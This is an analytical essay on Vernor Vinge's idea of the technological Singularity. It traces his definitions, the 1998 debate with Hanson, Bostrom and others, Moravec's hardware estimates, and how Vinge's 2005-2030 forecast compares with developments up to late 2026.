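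Early in the story, one character asks another whether she has heard of Singularity, and credits the idea to Vinge. In the passage the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, the character explains it as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up "will overwhelm us". This explanation is closer to von Neumann's remark than to the Omni column. Readers of Analog thus encountered Vinge's term four years before the NASA symposium, but with a definition that didn't mention superhuman intelligence, which he considered essential.

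## What Vinge meant by the Singularity

Vinge's 1993 essay identifies the Singularity by its cause, the creation by technology of "entities with greater than human intelligence", whereas Stiegler's character identified it by the pace of change. Vinge also describes it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The models fail as a consequence, because minds unlike ours have taken over the work of making progress.

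Vinge wasn't entirely consistent about what defines the Singularity. Early in the essay he calls superhumanity its essence, but in the second part he says the essence is the "intellectual runaway". A runaway requires more than superhumanity, because a superhuman mind could exist without quickly producing a better one. Vinge was more careful in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), for which the economist Robin Hanson collected comments from thirteen people. Replying to them, Vinge reduced his idea to two points, neither of which includes a runaway: superhuman intelligence is "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

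### The four routes

The first of Vinge's four routes to such an intelligence is a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. He puts "awake" in quotation marks and never defines it, though he later writes of self-aware machines. His definition doesn't strictly need the word, because a machine that out-thought every human without any inner experience would still have greater than human intelligence. In the slides for his 2005 talk, Vinge asks only for "creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans".

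A large computer network might also "wake up" together with its users. This mind would include people, and it could arise without anyone setting out to build it. Vinge saw something like it in Usenet. He thought the computer systems of 1993 would break under their own complexity without the edge that Usenet's "group mind" gave system administrators. He added that if networked processors spread into enough everyday objects, it might seem as if all our artifacts had suddenly woken.

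The other two routes enhance individual people, through very close links with computers or through biology. All the routes except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware.

Vinge treats the number of routes as another reason to be confident that the event will occur. This reasoning is sound only to the extent that the routes can fail independently. If hardware stopped improving, machines, networks and interfaces would all stall, and only the biological route would remain.

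The list also leaves the threshold for superhuman intelligence vague. Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. By that measure some people were already superhuman in 1993, yet he plainly didn't think the Singularity had happened. Groups raise the same problem. In a message to the Extropians, a futurist email list, on 16 September 1998, Vinge recalled an audience member at the 1982 conference who thought one version of the Singularity had happened centuries ago. In that version, which Gregory Stock later called "Metaman", humanity and its machines form a single superorganism. In 2005 Vinge described humanity as a whole as "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". His requirement that progress become qualitatively less understandable is the best way to exclude these cases. A large company can do things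 that no employee could do alone, but people can still study how it does them.

By 1998 Vinge had added another route, fine-grained distributed systems, in which very large numbers of small processors work together. Although he called betting on such things foolish, he ranked a very sudden transition through these systems as the most likely outcome. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity because engineers would never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification, which he had called the easier road in 1993, tied for third with Metaman.

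### What the word borrows from mathematics and physics

In his 2005 slides, Vinge defined a mathematical singularity as a place where "some regularity property is lost", and added that nothing there has to become infinite. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction explains it as a point where a graph veers off towards infinity, which is true of only some singularities.

The absolute value function, |x|, is a simple example. Its graph is a V with its corner at zero. The slope is −1 to the left of the corner, +1 to the right, and undefined at the corner. The function doesn't become infinite there, since its value is zero. But someone who saw only the left side and extended the line would be wrong about everything beyond the corner.

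An exponential curve, by contrast, has no singularity at any finite date, because it grows without limit but stays finite and smooth at every moment. Its shape therefore can't justify the name "Singularity", although Vinge writes of an "exponential runaway". He conceded in 1998 that the word's greatest weakness was that it suggests something becomes infinite. Peter McCluskey, one of Hanson's commentators, had proposed "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked it, but noted that people sometimes associate transcendence with religion.

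According to the slides, Vinge took from physics the idea of a place where "the rules profoundly change" and where what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". His 1998 explanation is more modest, comparing the Singularity to the singularities of general relativity, where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". When one model fails, another may still work. Many physicists expect a theory of quantum gravity to describe what happens at the centre of a black hole, where Einstein's equations break down. The analogy therefore fits the claim that our present ways of forecasting will stop working, but it doesn't support the claim that nobody could ever find better ones.

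Some Extropians preferred the word "horizon", because a horizon moves as the observer moves. In a reply of 19 September 1998, Vinge agreed that it was the better word for a person who became greater than human. He kept "singularity" because he expected a change about as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and because "horizon" implies that the same person is still there to see the next horizon. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. He thought this change was too large for the horizon metaphor, even though the child could be called an enhanced embryo.

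### Fast progress and Stent's golden age

Vinge's slides compare the Singularity with other radical changes: printing, agriculture, fire, the runaway complexity described in Ulam's tribute, the rise of humankind among the animals and the beginning of life. He thought the rise of humankind was perhaps the closest comparison. When humans appeared, a new kind of mind began to do the inventing, whereas people remained the inventors after printing and agriculture transformed what they could do.

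Vinge contrasts the Singularity with the future that Gunther Stent described in *The Coming of the Golden Age*, subtitled "A View of the End of Progress". In Vinge's version of that future, computer performance improves until the early 2000s and then levels off, because engineers can't automate the increasingly complex work of designing the next generation. People have some very powerful hardware and superb signal processing, but nothing ever wakes up. Vinge writes that this would probably look like a golden age, and that "it would also be an end of progress". He notes that Stent himself, on page 137, names the development of transhuman intelligence as sufficient to overturn his projections.

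Vinge had imagined life in such a world. Some of his novels take place in the "Slow Zone", a region of the galaxy where technology stops advancing after a few hundred years and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams". He found the prospect of ten thousand years of legacy software almost as intimidating as the Singularity.

The contrast makes his definition clearer, because both futures follow the same decades of rapid hardware improvement and differ only in whether a superhuman mind appears. But Vinge is too quick to conclude that progress would stop without superhuman minds. People might keep making discoveries at roughly the present rate for a very long time.

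### Bostrom's three claims and Sandberg's three readings

In his comment for Hanson's discussion, *Singularity and Predictability* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that writers used "the singularity" for different things, and that sometimes a single writer did. He separated three claims:

- Verticality: at some point the speed of technological development becomes extremely great.
- Superintelligence: people create superhuman artificial intelligence.
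- Unpredictability: beyond some point we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell which belonged to the definition. If superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but people could still predict a good deal, then either there was no singularity, or there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling so that people didn't misunderstand each other.

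Vinge's replies mostly settle what he meant by the Singularity. The event is superintelligence, though he would include enhanced humans and networks, which Bostrom's wording leaves out. He calls verticality "just a plausible side effect". He keeps a weaker form of unpredictability, that progress would be less understandable.

The Australian writer Damien Broderick reported a different classification by the Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg. In the "Transcension", people become something completely different and unknowable by augmenting themselves or copying their minds into computers. The "Inflexion Point" is where the steep S-curve of progress begins to slow. The "Wall", or "Prediction Horizon", is the date after which events become too strange for us to predict or understand.

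The Inflexion Point is almost the opposite of what Vinge meant, and closer to Stent's view. It isn't a singularity in the mathematical sense either, since an S-curve is smooth throughout. Vinge told Broderick that the Wall was part of what he had meant to convey. The Transcension resembles the last part of his essay, but Sandberg thought it the most dangerous reading. People who hold it tend to end discussions by saying that nobody can predict anything after the singularity, much as believers end them with "It is the Will of God", and the idea leaves many people feeling helpless.

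The confusion has lasted. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence who had taken part in Hanson's discussion, again found three schools of thought, and argued that their core claims support one another while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, it is hard to believe both that smooth curves let us date future inventions and that the future is completely unpredictable. A more recent philosophical paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses "singularity hypothesis" for the claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate until it produces a discontinuity in human history. Vinge's definition includes no such quantity, so an argument that growth won't accelerate would count against the runaway he described but wouldn't show that people can't create superhuman minds.

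### Three hard cases

Bostrom expected progress to be very fast by today's standards if engineers learned to build almost anything atom by atom but nobody created a superhuman mind. He still didn't think there would be a singularity, because the design problems would be huge and it would presumably take several years before most products were made in the new way. Vinge agreed for much the same reason, though he expected the complexity of tools and design problems to make progress as a whole level off, as in Stent's golden age. His definition also implies that there would be no singularity even if the design work turned out to be easy, because humans would still be the most intelligent designers, however fast progress became.

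A transition that lasts for decades is harder to classify. Vinge allowed for a soft takeoff, which would take years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. Hanson quotes him as giving it "about a century". This case fits the definition, since superhuman minds do appear. But people would have time to revise their models, and Vinge admitted that those who had enhanced themselves might cope easily with the change. There might then be no single point at which anyone had to discard everything they believed. Vinge seems to have seen this difficulty, because in his 1998 list of outcomes he put a singularity that is "not recognizable" in the same entry as one that doesn't happen.

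Finally, Bostrom argued that anyone who knew a superintelligence's values could predict roughly how the world would end up, because it would be powerful enough to reshape the world to suit those values. He called this the "track hypothesis". He argued that a superintelligence will have its creators' values unless they make a serious mistake. He didn't expect it to rebel in favour of some worthier goal, since that tendency is at most a feature of human psychology. It could just as well turn the universe into park benches, although it is hard to see why anyone would build it to do so.

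On Vinge's definition this would still be the Singularity, and progress might still be harder to understand than before. Someone who hires an excellent tax lawyer can predict a smaller bill without being able to follow the lawyer's argument. Bostrom accepted similar limits. Even if we knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure, we might not be able to work out what arrangement of matter would do it, or imagine how the result would feel. The weak part of his argument is the condition that nobody makes a serious mistake, because a forecaster would have to know in advance who will build the machine and whether they will succeed in giving it the values they intend.

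### How unpredictable the future would be

The claim that we can know nothing about the world after the Singularity depends on three premises: superhuman minds control what happens, humans cannot understand those minds, and nothing else limits the outcome enough to make a forecast useful.

The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superhuman machines would control everything people care about, pointing out that humans have never dominated bacteria. Vinge found the comparison especially interesting and agreed that humans and superhumans might coexist, perhaps because superhuman minds would prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star. He added that second-rate and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in our part of the universe. If Nielsen is right, parts of human life could remain about as predictable as they are now.

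Vinge supports the idea that humans couldn't understand superhuman minds mainly with an analogy. *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, a piece in the newsletter of Max More, another of Hanson's commentators, quotes Vinge contrasting Mark Twain with a goldfish to explain why this change would be unknowable in a different way from earlier technical change. Hanson objected that a creature with human-level thought can understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. This is a good objection, because people can learn about things they could never have invented, whereas a goldfish can't understand explanations at all.

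Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He also said that a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. In this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman being might be no deeper than a human mind, but it would draw on extraordinarily good intuition produced by vast unconscious processing. People could perhaps talk to such a being and understand its decisions, but not see how it reached them.

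Bostrom challenged the remaining premise with examples. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought economics would predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences. Both forecasts rest on assumptions about what such minds would want, and a superintelligence that did not want to expand would disprove the first. But both are reasonable guesses, and if superintelligences were completely unpredictable, nobody could have any reason to prefer one guess to another.

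*Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 post on the Extropians' list, pointed out that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, yet nobody calls the nineteenth century a singularity. On this reading, Vinge worried that we would be unable even to imagine the possibilities. That would explain why he thought the Singularity differed from ordinary uncertainty, but it is a very strong claim, and his essay describes several possible futures in some detail.

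Bostrom's most important objection was practical. He argued that if we could know nothing about the results of our actions after the Singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it happen in a desirable way. This follows if the ignorance is total, though people could still have a reason to delay the Singularity to protect the life they have now. Total ignorance would also contradict the part of Vinge's essay in which he writes that people are free "to establish initial conditions" and make some outcomes less harmful than others. Vinge compares them to someone who sets off an avalanche, and he admits that the right nudge may not be clear. But people have reason to look for the right nudge only if they think some nudges are likely to turn out better than others.

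Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others not to try. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft takeoff. He still felt drawn to the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he was prepared to defend only a mild one, that progress in their world would be different in kind from past progress and harder to know about.

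On 7 September 1998, Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". He thought the central disagreement was now about timing. He expected most thoughtful people to grant that if our descendants kept improving their technology for another billion years, they might well create superhuman minds and a world that we would find very difficult to picture. Vinge expected the minds within a few decades, and the unimaginable world within a few years after that.

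## The forecast of 2005 to 2030 and the record so far

Hanson's remaining disagreement with Vinge was about timing, and Vinge had given dates that anyone can now check. In the abstract, Vinge predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by March 2023, and that the human era will end "shortly after". On the next page he goes further and writes that people will create it within those thirty years. He then adds, more loosely, that he will be surprised if this happens before 2005 or after 2030.

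Vinge attaches no probabilities to his forecast, so "surprised" could mean one chance in five or one in fifty. He also says he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", which suggests his best guess was closer to 2013 than to 2030. He doesn't define "shortly after" either, but he expected people to be in the Post-Human era within a month or two of the Singularity, or perhaps a day or two.

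Vinge named specific years in response to a jibe by Charles Platt, a science fiction writer and journalist, that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Someone who always predicts a thing "within thirty years" can repeat the forecast forever without being wrong. Vinge gave fixed dates to avoid this "relative-time ambiguity". The Australian economist John Quiggin makes much the same joke in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The joke doesn't apply to Vinge, because his deadline stays at 2030.

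### The hardware trend

Vinge says he based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, for which he cites Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec estimated how much computing the brain does, plotted the falling cost of computing, and extended the trend to the point where computers would match that amount.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains how he estimated the brain's computing speed. He started with the retina, because researchers know what it does and had written computer vision programs that do roughly the same. Matching its detection of edges and motion would take about a billion operations per second. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get ten trillion (10<sup>13</sup>) for the whole brain. In *Mind Children* he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach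 it by 2030.

The scaling is the weak step because it assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina. Moravec's own figure kept rising. In the early 1970s he had counted switching operations and got one trillion. In the 1990s he got 100 trillion by scaling by volume instead of neuron count, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But exponential growth limits how much such errors change the forecast date. If computers double in speed every 18 months, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the date only five years too early.

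Moravec was more cautious than Vinge about what would follow. In his paper for the Ohio symposium, printed in NASA's proceedings, he wrote that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, and that hardware should match human intelligence in less than fifty years. He expected robots that could replace people in every essential task only after 2050. Vinge therefore adopted Moravec's trend but not his timetable. Moravec thought that seeing and moving in the real world were vastly harder for machines than reasoning, and he expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" by the 2030s. If a machine that reasons better than any person but lacks everyday physical skills counts as superhuman intelligence, the two men's forecasts were only a few years apart.

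### The workshop at Thinking Machines

Vinge's other evidence came from an August 1992 workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer company in Massachusetts. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist on a non-biological substrate and that algorithms are central to minds, but they disagreed about hardware. The disagreement is more useful, because the agreement is weak evidence that machines can think. As Vinge admits, it is unsurprising given the workshop's title.

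A minority thought the brain was at most a thousand times more powerful than the largest computers of 1992. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the brain might be as much as ten billion times more powerful than those computers.

Vinge doesn't convert these gaps into dates. One order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings, which take about five years at 18 months each.

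| View at the workshop | Brain compared with the largest 1992 computers | Time to parity | Date of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic minority | up to 1,000 times more powerful | up to 15 years | by 2007 |
| Majority | about 100 to 100 million times | 10 to 40 years | 2002 to 2032 |
| Pessimistic minority | up to 10 billion times | up to 50 years | as late as 2042 |

The result depends heavily on the rate. At Moravec's pace of a thousandfold every 20 years, three orders of magnitude would take 20 years and ten about 67.

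The majority's range is very close to Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030. He doesn't explain how he chose those years, but he may well have had this range in mind. If so, his latest date was too early by his own reasoning. He thought that writing the software would probably be "a tricky process", with many false starts, and that self-aware machines would therefore not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. If hardware might not match a brain until 2032, the machines might arrive later still.

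### Reasons for doubt

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never happen, and he cited two arguments against thinking machines. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of rules could prove, so thinking must involve something that no computer program does. The philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined a man who knows no Chinese answering Chinese messages by following written rules. The man's answers might be perfect, but he would not understand the messages, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

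Penrose's argument is a greater challenge to Vinge's forecast than Searle's. If Penrose is right, people can do some things that computers can't. Searle's argument is about understanding, and a machine that understood nothing in his sense might still make better plans and discoveries than any human.

The pessimists at the workshop based their argument on biology. Vinge cites Steen Rasmussen and colleagues (1991), who modelled the protein skeleton inside each neuron as a computing device. If neurons work this way, each one is more like a small computer than a switch, and Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would be far too low.

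Vinge expected that if the doubters were right, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and Stent's golden age would begin. He returned to this possibility in a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*.

### Hardware since 1993

Hardware kept improving. The CM-5, built by Thinking Machines, led the first TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in June 1993, with about 60 billion calculations per second on a standard test. In June 2026, LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, took first place with 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 billion billion calculations per second (TOP500, 2026). That is about 37 million times as fast as the CM-5, which means the top speed doubled every 16 months on average for 33 years.

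Hardware parity came early by Moravec's original estimate of ten trillion operations per second. He reports that several supercomputers exceeded that speed by the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech reached it by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, several years before he had forecast that a $10 million machine would. LineShine runs at about 22,000 times his later estimate of 100 trillion operations per second.

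Computers have not yet closed the pessimists' gap on this measure. A machine ten billion times as fast as the CM-5 would be about 270 times as fast as LineShine.

Processor clock speed did level off when Vinge said it might. Weng Binkai (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports that the processors in the supercomputer LineShine run at 1.55 gigahertz, a speed ordinary home computers had passed by the early 2000s. Engineers stopped raising clock speeds mainly because faster chips ran too hot. Instead, they used more processors at once, and LineShine has nearly 13.8 million processor cores.

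Growth and turnover on the list have slowed more recently. According to Weng, only 27 of the 500 systems in November 2026 were new, the fewest since the list began, and the combined performance of all 500 had risen by 4.4% in six months. A doubling every 18 months would have produced a rise of 26%. Shilov (2026) explains in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that AI data centers are taking the new hardware. Without that explanation, the slowdown would look like the sign of failure that Vinge described, two decades late. Weng cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the AI computing power added worldwide each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and that the installed total equals more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips.

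An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the low precision that AI systems use, so about 600,000 of them would match even the pessimists' figure for the brain. The comparison is generous because supercomputers on the list have to calculate much more precisely. Still, it suggests that a lack of raw computing power is no longer a strong reason to think superhuman machines are impossible.

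Vinge was right about the hardware trend and right that software would take longer. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure about twenty years before AI systems became impressive at intellectual work. But he was wrong that hardware would soon stall without thinking machines to design it. Engineers kept improving it with ordinary design tools and a great deal of money. Hardware could evidently keep improving whether or not a Singularity was coming, so its continued progress is weaker evidence for one than he would have expected.

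### The dates

Nobody created superhuman intelligence before 2005, so Vinge was right about the early end of his window.

Vinge's prediction that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, by 2023, has failed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), recalls that a model in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. A machine could be bad at arithmetic and still be highly intelligent, but nothing else about the systems of early 2023 made them more intelligent than people in general.

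Whether people had the *means* by 2023 is harder to judge, and I would not give Vinge credit for this yet. People had more than enough hardware by Moravec's estimate, and they knew how to train very large neural networks, the approach behind today's systems. But a method is a means only if it works, and nobody has shown that this one leads to superhuman intelligence. If someone creates superhuman intelligence in the next few years by improving on those methods, a generous reader could say that the means existed in 2023.

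The 2030 date has not yet passed, and it looks much less far-fetched than it did in 2023. In 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Patel notes that OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve it. He argues that wherever people can check the answers and give AI systems thousands of rounds of practice, as in programming contests and well-defined open problems in mathematics, the systems have gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years.

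This also weakens Penrose's argument as a reason to expect failure, because if mathematics depended on an ability that computers lack, one would expect them to do badly at its hardest problems. It doesn't refute the argument, because Penrose was concerned with truths that a given set of rules can't prove, while a program can in principle find any proof within the rules by searching for long enough.

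Patel's condition about checking answers matters because much of what people do with their intelligence, such as running a government department or raising a child, has no answer that anyone can quickly check. Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people in *all* intellectual activities, and today's systems do not meet it. Vinge predicted only "greater than human intelligence" and never said how many abilities that covers, so people could agree on the facts and still dispute whether his forecast came true.

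People already disagree about whether the singularity has begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that it was under way. In July 2026, the experts in the University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* answered that today's systems neither exceed human intelligence nor make themselves smarter. They attribute both requirements to Vinge, although self-improvement is a consequence he expected and not part of his basic definition. Their answer also came before the Navier–Stokes result, and researchers now disagree about how much AI is speeding up its own development.

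Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, makes a more lasting objection in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He points out that intelligence has many dimensions and that progress has been large on some and small on others. He doubts that later generations will call any single moment the Singularity, and if there is such a moment, he doesn't expect it this decade. His first point fits the record well. Machines became superhuman at arithmetic long ago and at chess in the 1990s, and they are now becoming so in parts of mathematics. His second point is a forecast like Vinge's, and people will be able to check both at about the same time.

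The human era has not ended. Smith reports that people in San Francisco are arguing about whether to slow down or pause AI progress, which they would have little reason to do if humans no longer had any influence over it. But Vinge expected the human era to end only after the Singularity, so its continuation is not separate evidence against his forecast.

### The predicted symptoms

Vinge also listed changes he expected people to notice in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s as the Singularity approached. The most important was that automation would replace "higher and higher level jobs". He noted that programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design already did much of the low-level drudgery, and he thought a shrinking elite was doing the truly productive work. He wrote that predictions of "true technological unemployment" would finally come true.

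The first half of this prediction has held up well. Software has moved from doing an engineer's algebra to proving theorems and writing programs. Quiggin (2026), who is no enthusiast, names coding and mathematics in *The singularity and the knife-edge* as the fields that AI may radically transform.

The unemployment Vinge forecast has not arrived. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* describes a bet that suggests what it might look like. One bettor has staked $5,000 that the American economy will still be normal in three years. He loses if unemployment rises above 18%, if employment in professional and business services falls by more than 35% from its February 2026 level, or if median household income falls by more than 40% relative to the mean. The last condition is a fair test of Vinge's shrinking elite, because the median would fall far below the mean if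 a few people earned most of the money. In late 2026, US unemployment is far below 18%.

These thresholds are so extreme that the sceptic could win the bet during a severe slump. Unemployment of 15% would count as normal under the bet, though the United States has not had a lasting rate that high since the 1930s. If he wins, AI will not have replaced most office workers by 2029, but it might still have replaced many.

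The speakers in Ohio had disagreed about this too. In the panel discussion that NASA printed, Moravec imagined companies automating every job from the factory floor to the president's office, and paying taxes to support a retired human race. Myron Krueger, the virtual reality pioneer, predicted instead that "we will invent tasks for ourselves". The employment record so far favours Krueger, but machines still could not do most jobs in that period, so the record is weak evidence of what would happen if they could.

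Vinge's second symptom was that ideas would spread ever faster. When he began writing, it took decades for a new idea to enter the general culture, and by 1993 he thought it took about eighteen months. He offers no measurements and admits that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He predicted that the notion of the Singularity would become "a commonplace", and in the technology industry it has, but this took some forty years from the Omni column, which makes his own idea a poor example of the trend. Smith finds that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on an intelligence explosion, and *Understanding AI as a social technology* treats speculations like Vinge's as an essential part of modern AI's origin story.

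Vinge also expected other creative people to run into the difficulty science fiction writers had in imagining the future. Comic book writers had told him they worried about creating spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. Image generators have now made spectacular pictures easy to make, which is roughly what those writers feared, though this is a much smaller problem than being unable to imagine the future.

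Finally, Vinge thought the event that set off the Singularity would probably surprise even the researchers involved. He imagined one of them protesting that all the previous models had been "catatonic" and that the team had only been "tweaking some parameters". Nobody can score this prediction, since the event hasn't happened, but the joke describes modern AI development rather well. At the Ohio panel, Moravec explained that researchers were replacing robot programs that had a few settings, tuned by hand, with programs that had several thousand, tuned by another program until the robot performed well. Today's large models have many billions of such settings. Their developers choose the training method but have to test the finished model to find out what it can do, so its abilities can surprise them.

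### Quiggin's objection

Vinge predicted that critics of machine intelligence would have good press "for a while yet", at least until hardware matched the brain. Their good press has lasted longer than that. Most of Quiggin's October article is a reprint of his review of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which he had posted in draft as *Singularity draft review* (2005). Kurzweil, an American inventor, had made a case similar to Vinge's but with far more confidence in the trend lines.

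Quiggin's main complaint in 2005 was that progress had been fast in computing but slow almost everywhere else. His copy of the book took six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier. He thought nothing from recent biotechnology matched penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

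This is a good argument against the idea that all technology is accelerating, and Vinge's essay does begin by calling the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the twentieth century. It counts for less against his forecast, which could come true without faster cars if computers kept improving until they, or the people using them, became more intelligent than humans. Quiggin also noted in 2005 that the industry's plans for smaller components would allow perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power. The fastest supercomputer is now nearly 8,000 times as fast as the leading machine of late 2005, though much of that gain came from using more processors.

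In November 2026, Quiggin framed the question in terms of how much more computation people buy as it gets cheaper. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, total spending stays the same. Economists call this an elasticity of demand of one, and Quiggin says computing has stayed close to it for decades, which is why its share of the economy has remained roughly constant. If superintelligent agents are developed, he expects demand to grow so fast that AI takes over the economy. Otherwise, AI may transform a few fields and leave most others largely unaffected, in which case investors will lose most of the money they have put into giant data centers and the building boom will stop.

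He currently finds the second outcome a little more plausible, "but no one can tell for sure". The title of his October article suggests a much stronger position. If he is right, computing power could still level off before 2030 because customers would not pay for more of it. Vinge had feared that it might level off because engineers could no longer design it.

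## Why superhuman minds would speed up progress

Vinge expected progress to become much faster once minds greater than human were driving it. He gives his reasons in a single paragraph of the essay, which goes beyond Good's original statement mainly by explaining why greater intelligence would make progress faster. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. People can create a machine with human-level intelligence.
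2. If they can, somewhat greater minds will follow soon afterwards.
3. Greater minds make technical progress faster.
4. That progress includes making still greater minds, each one sooner than the last.

Penrose, Searle and the pessimists about hardware all attack the first premise. Someone who expects superhuman intelligence to come from enhanced people does not need this premise, because a human mind already exists to build on. Vinge supports the last premise only by writing that there "seems no reason" why progress would not include the creation of greater minds, and critics have since suggested several reasons.

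The philosopher of mind David Chalmers put the argument into a stricter form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argues that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, a more intelligent machine within decades of that, and, within further decades, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These deadlines are much looser than Vinge's. Each step also holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing prevents intelligent beings from using their ability to create others. Defeaters could include a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers thought they were a more serious obstacle than any technical limit, whereas Vinge thought competition would overcome any ban.

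### Whether a mind can design a greater one

During the panel discussion in Ohio, Geoffrey Landis asked how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself, and what it would have to go on, according to the transcript in NASA's proceedings. Vinge answered that perhaps the word "design" had to be weakened. If designing something means understanding it as well as you would understand a cabinet you had built, he said, then the being can't do it. But programmers on the largest systems had begun to work differently. They let their existing tools generate possible solutions, then used other tools and gut feeling to throw out the bad ones. They might not follow every step, but they could see what worked and do more of it. Vinge added that the makers would not understand the creature they ended up with, just as parents don't fully understand their children.

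Having children shows that people can create a mind without understanding it, but not that they can create one more intelligent than their own. Chalmers's version of the argument addresses this gap by claiming that people will probably reach human-level AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one that produces greater intelligence as people improve it. Having children is not extendible, because people could become very good at it without having more intelligent children. Writing programs and training machines are probably extendible.

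Generating candidates and discarding the bad ones also requires a way to tell which are better. Moravec told the panel that a search could find even clever algorithms "if you have a criterion for what you want", and mentioned chess and business. An audience member doubted that people could recognise a greater intelligence, any more than a rose bush can understand the deer that is eating it. Moravec's answer is better, because a chess player who loses every game knows that the opponent is stronger without understanding how. But his answer covers only abilities that somebody can score.

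In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Max More raised a different objection to the second premise. He did not doubt that people would eventually build human-level machines, but he saw no reason why greater ones should follow quickly. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and their cognitive scientists have not raised it. This is a fair warning, but it underrates engineers' ability to copy a program, change the copy and test it the same day, which nobody can do with a brain.

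### Natural selection, foresight and fast simulation

Vinge argues by analogy with evolution that greater minds would speed up progress. In natural selection, an animal has to grow a new kind of wing and live or die with it, so each trial takes a lifetime. In Vinge's words, "the world acts as its own simulator". A person can imagine the wing, see that it is too small and drop the idea within seconds. Vinge says that people can therefore solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argues that if machines ran such trials much faster still, the change would be as great as the one from the lower animals to humans.

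How much superhuman minds would speed up progress depends on the problem. A program can play chess against itself or check a proof without gathering data from the outside world. But a simulation of an ageing mouse is only as accurate as biologists' knowledge of mice, and to learn more they may have to wait two years for a mouse to grow old. As More also noted, a very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

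In his post of 7 September 1998, Hanson tested the analogy against history. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors behind it run faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed. He added that computers had become enormously faster over the previous century, yet the growth of the world economy had hardly sped up.

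Vinge could accept the point about brains, because people also make faster progress when there are more of them and they share what they learn. The point about computers is harder for him to answer. His best reply is that the computers of 1998 did only the calculations people gave them, while the rest of the research went on at a human pace. Hanson also argued that a one-time gain in thinking speed should produce a one-time jump in output, with no faster growth afterwards. Growth keeps accelerating only if the gain leads to further gains, as the fourth premise claims.

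### What "a still-shorter time scale" requires

Vinge writes that greater minds would create still greater ones "on a still-shorter time scale". A simple equation makes this exact:

dA/dt = cA<sup>r</sup>

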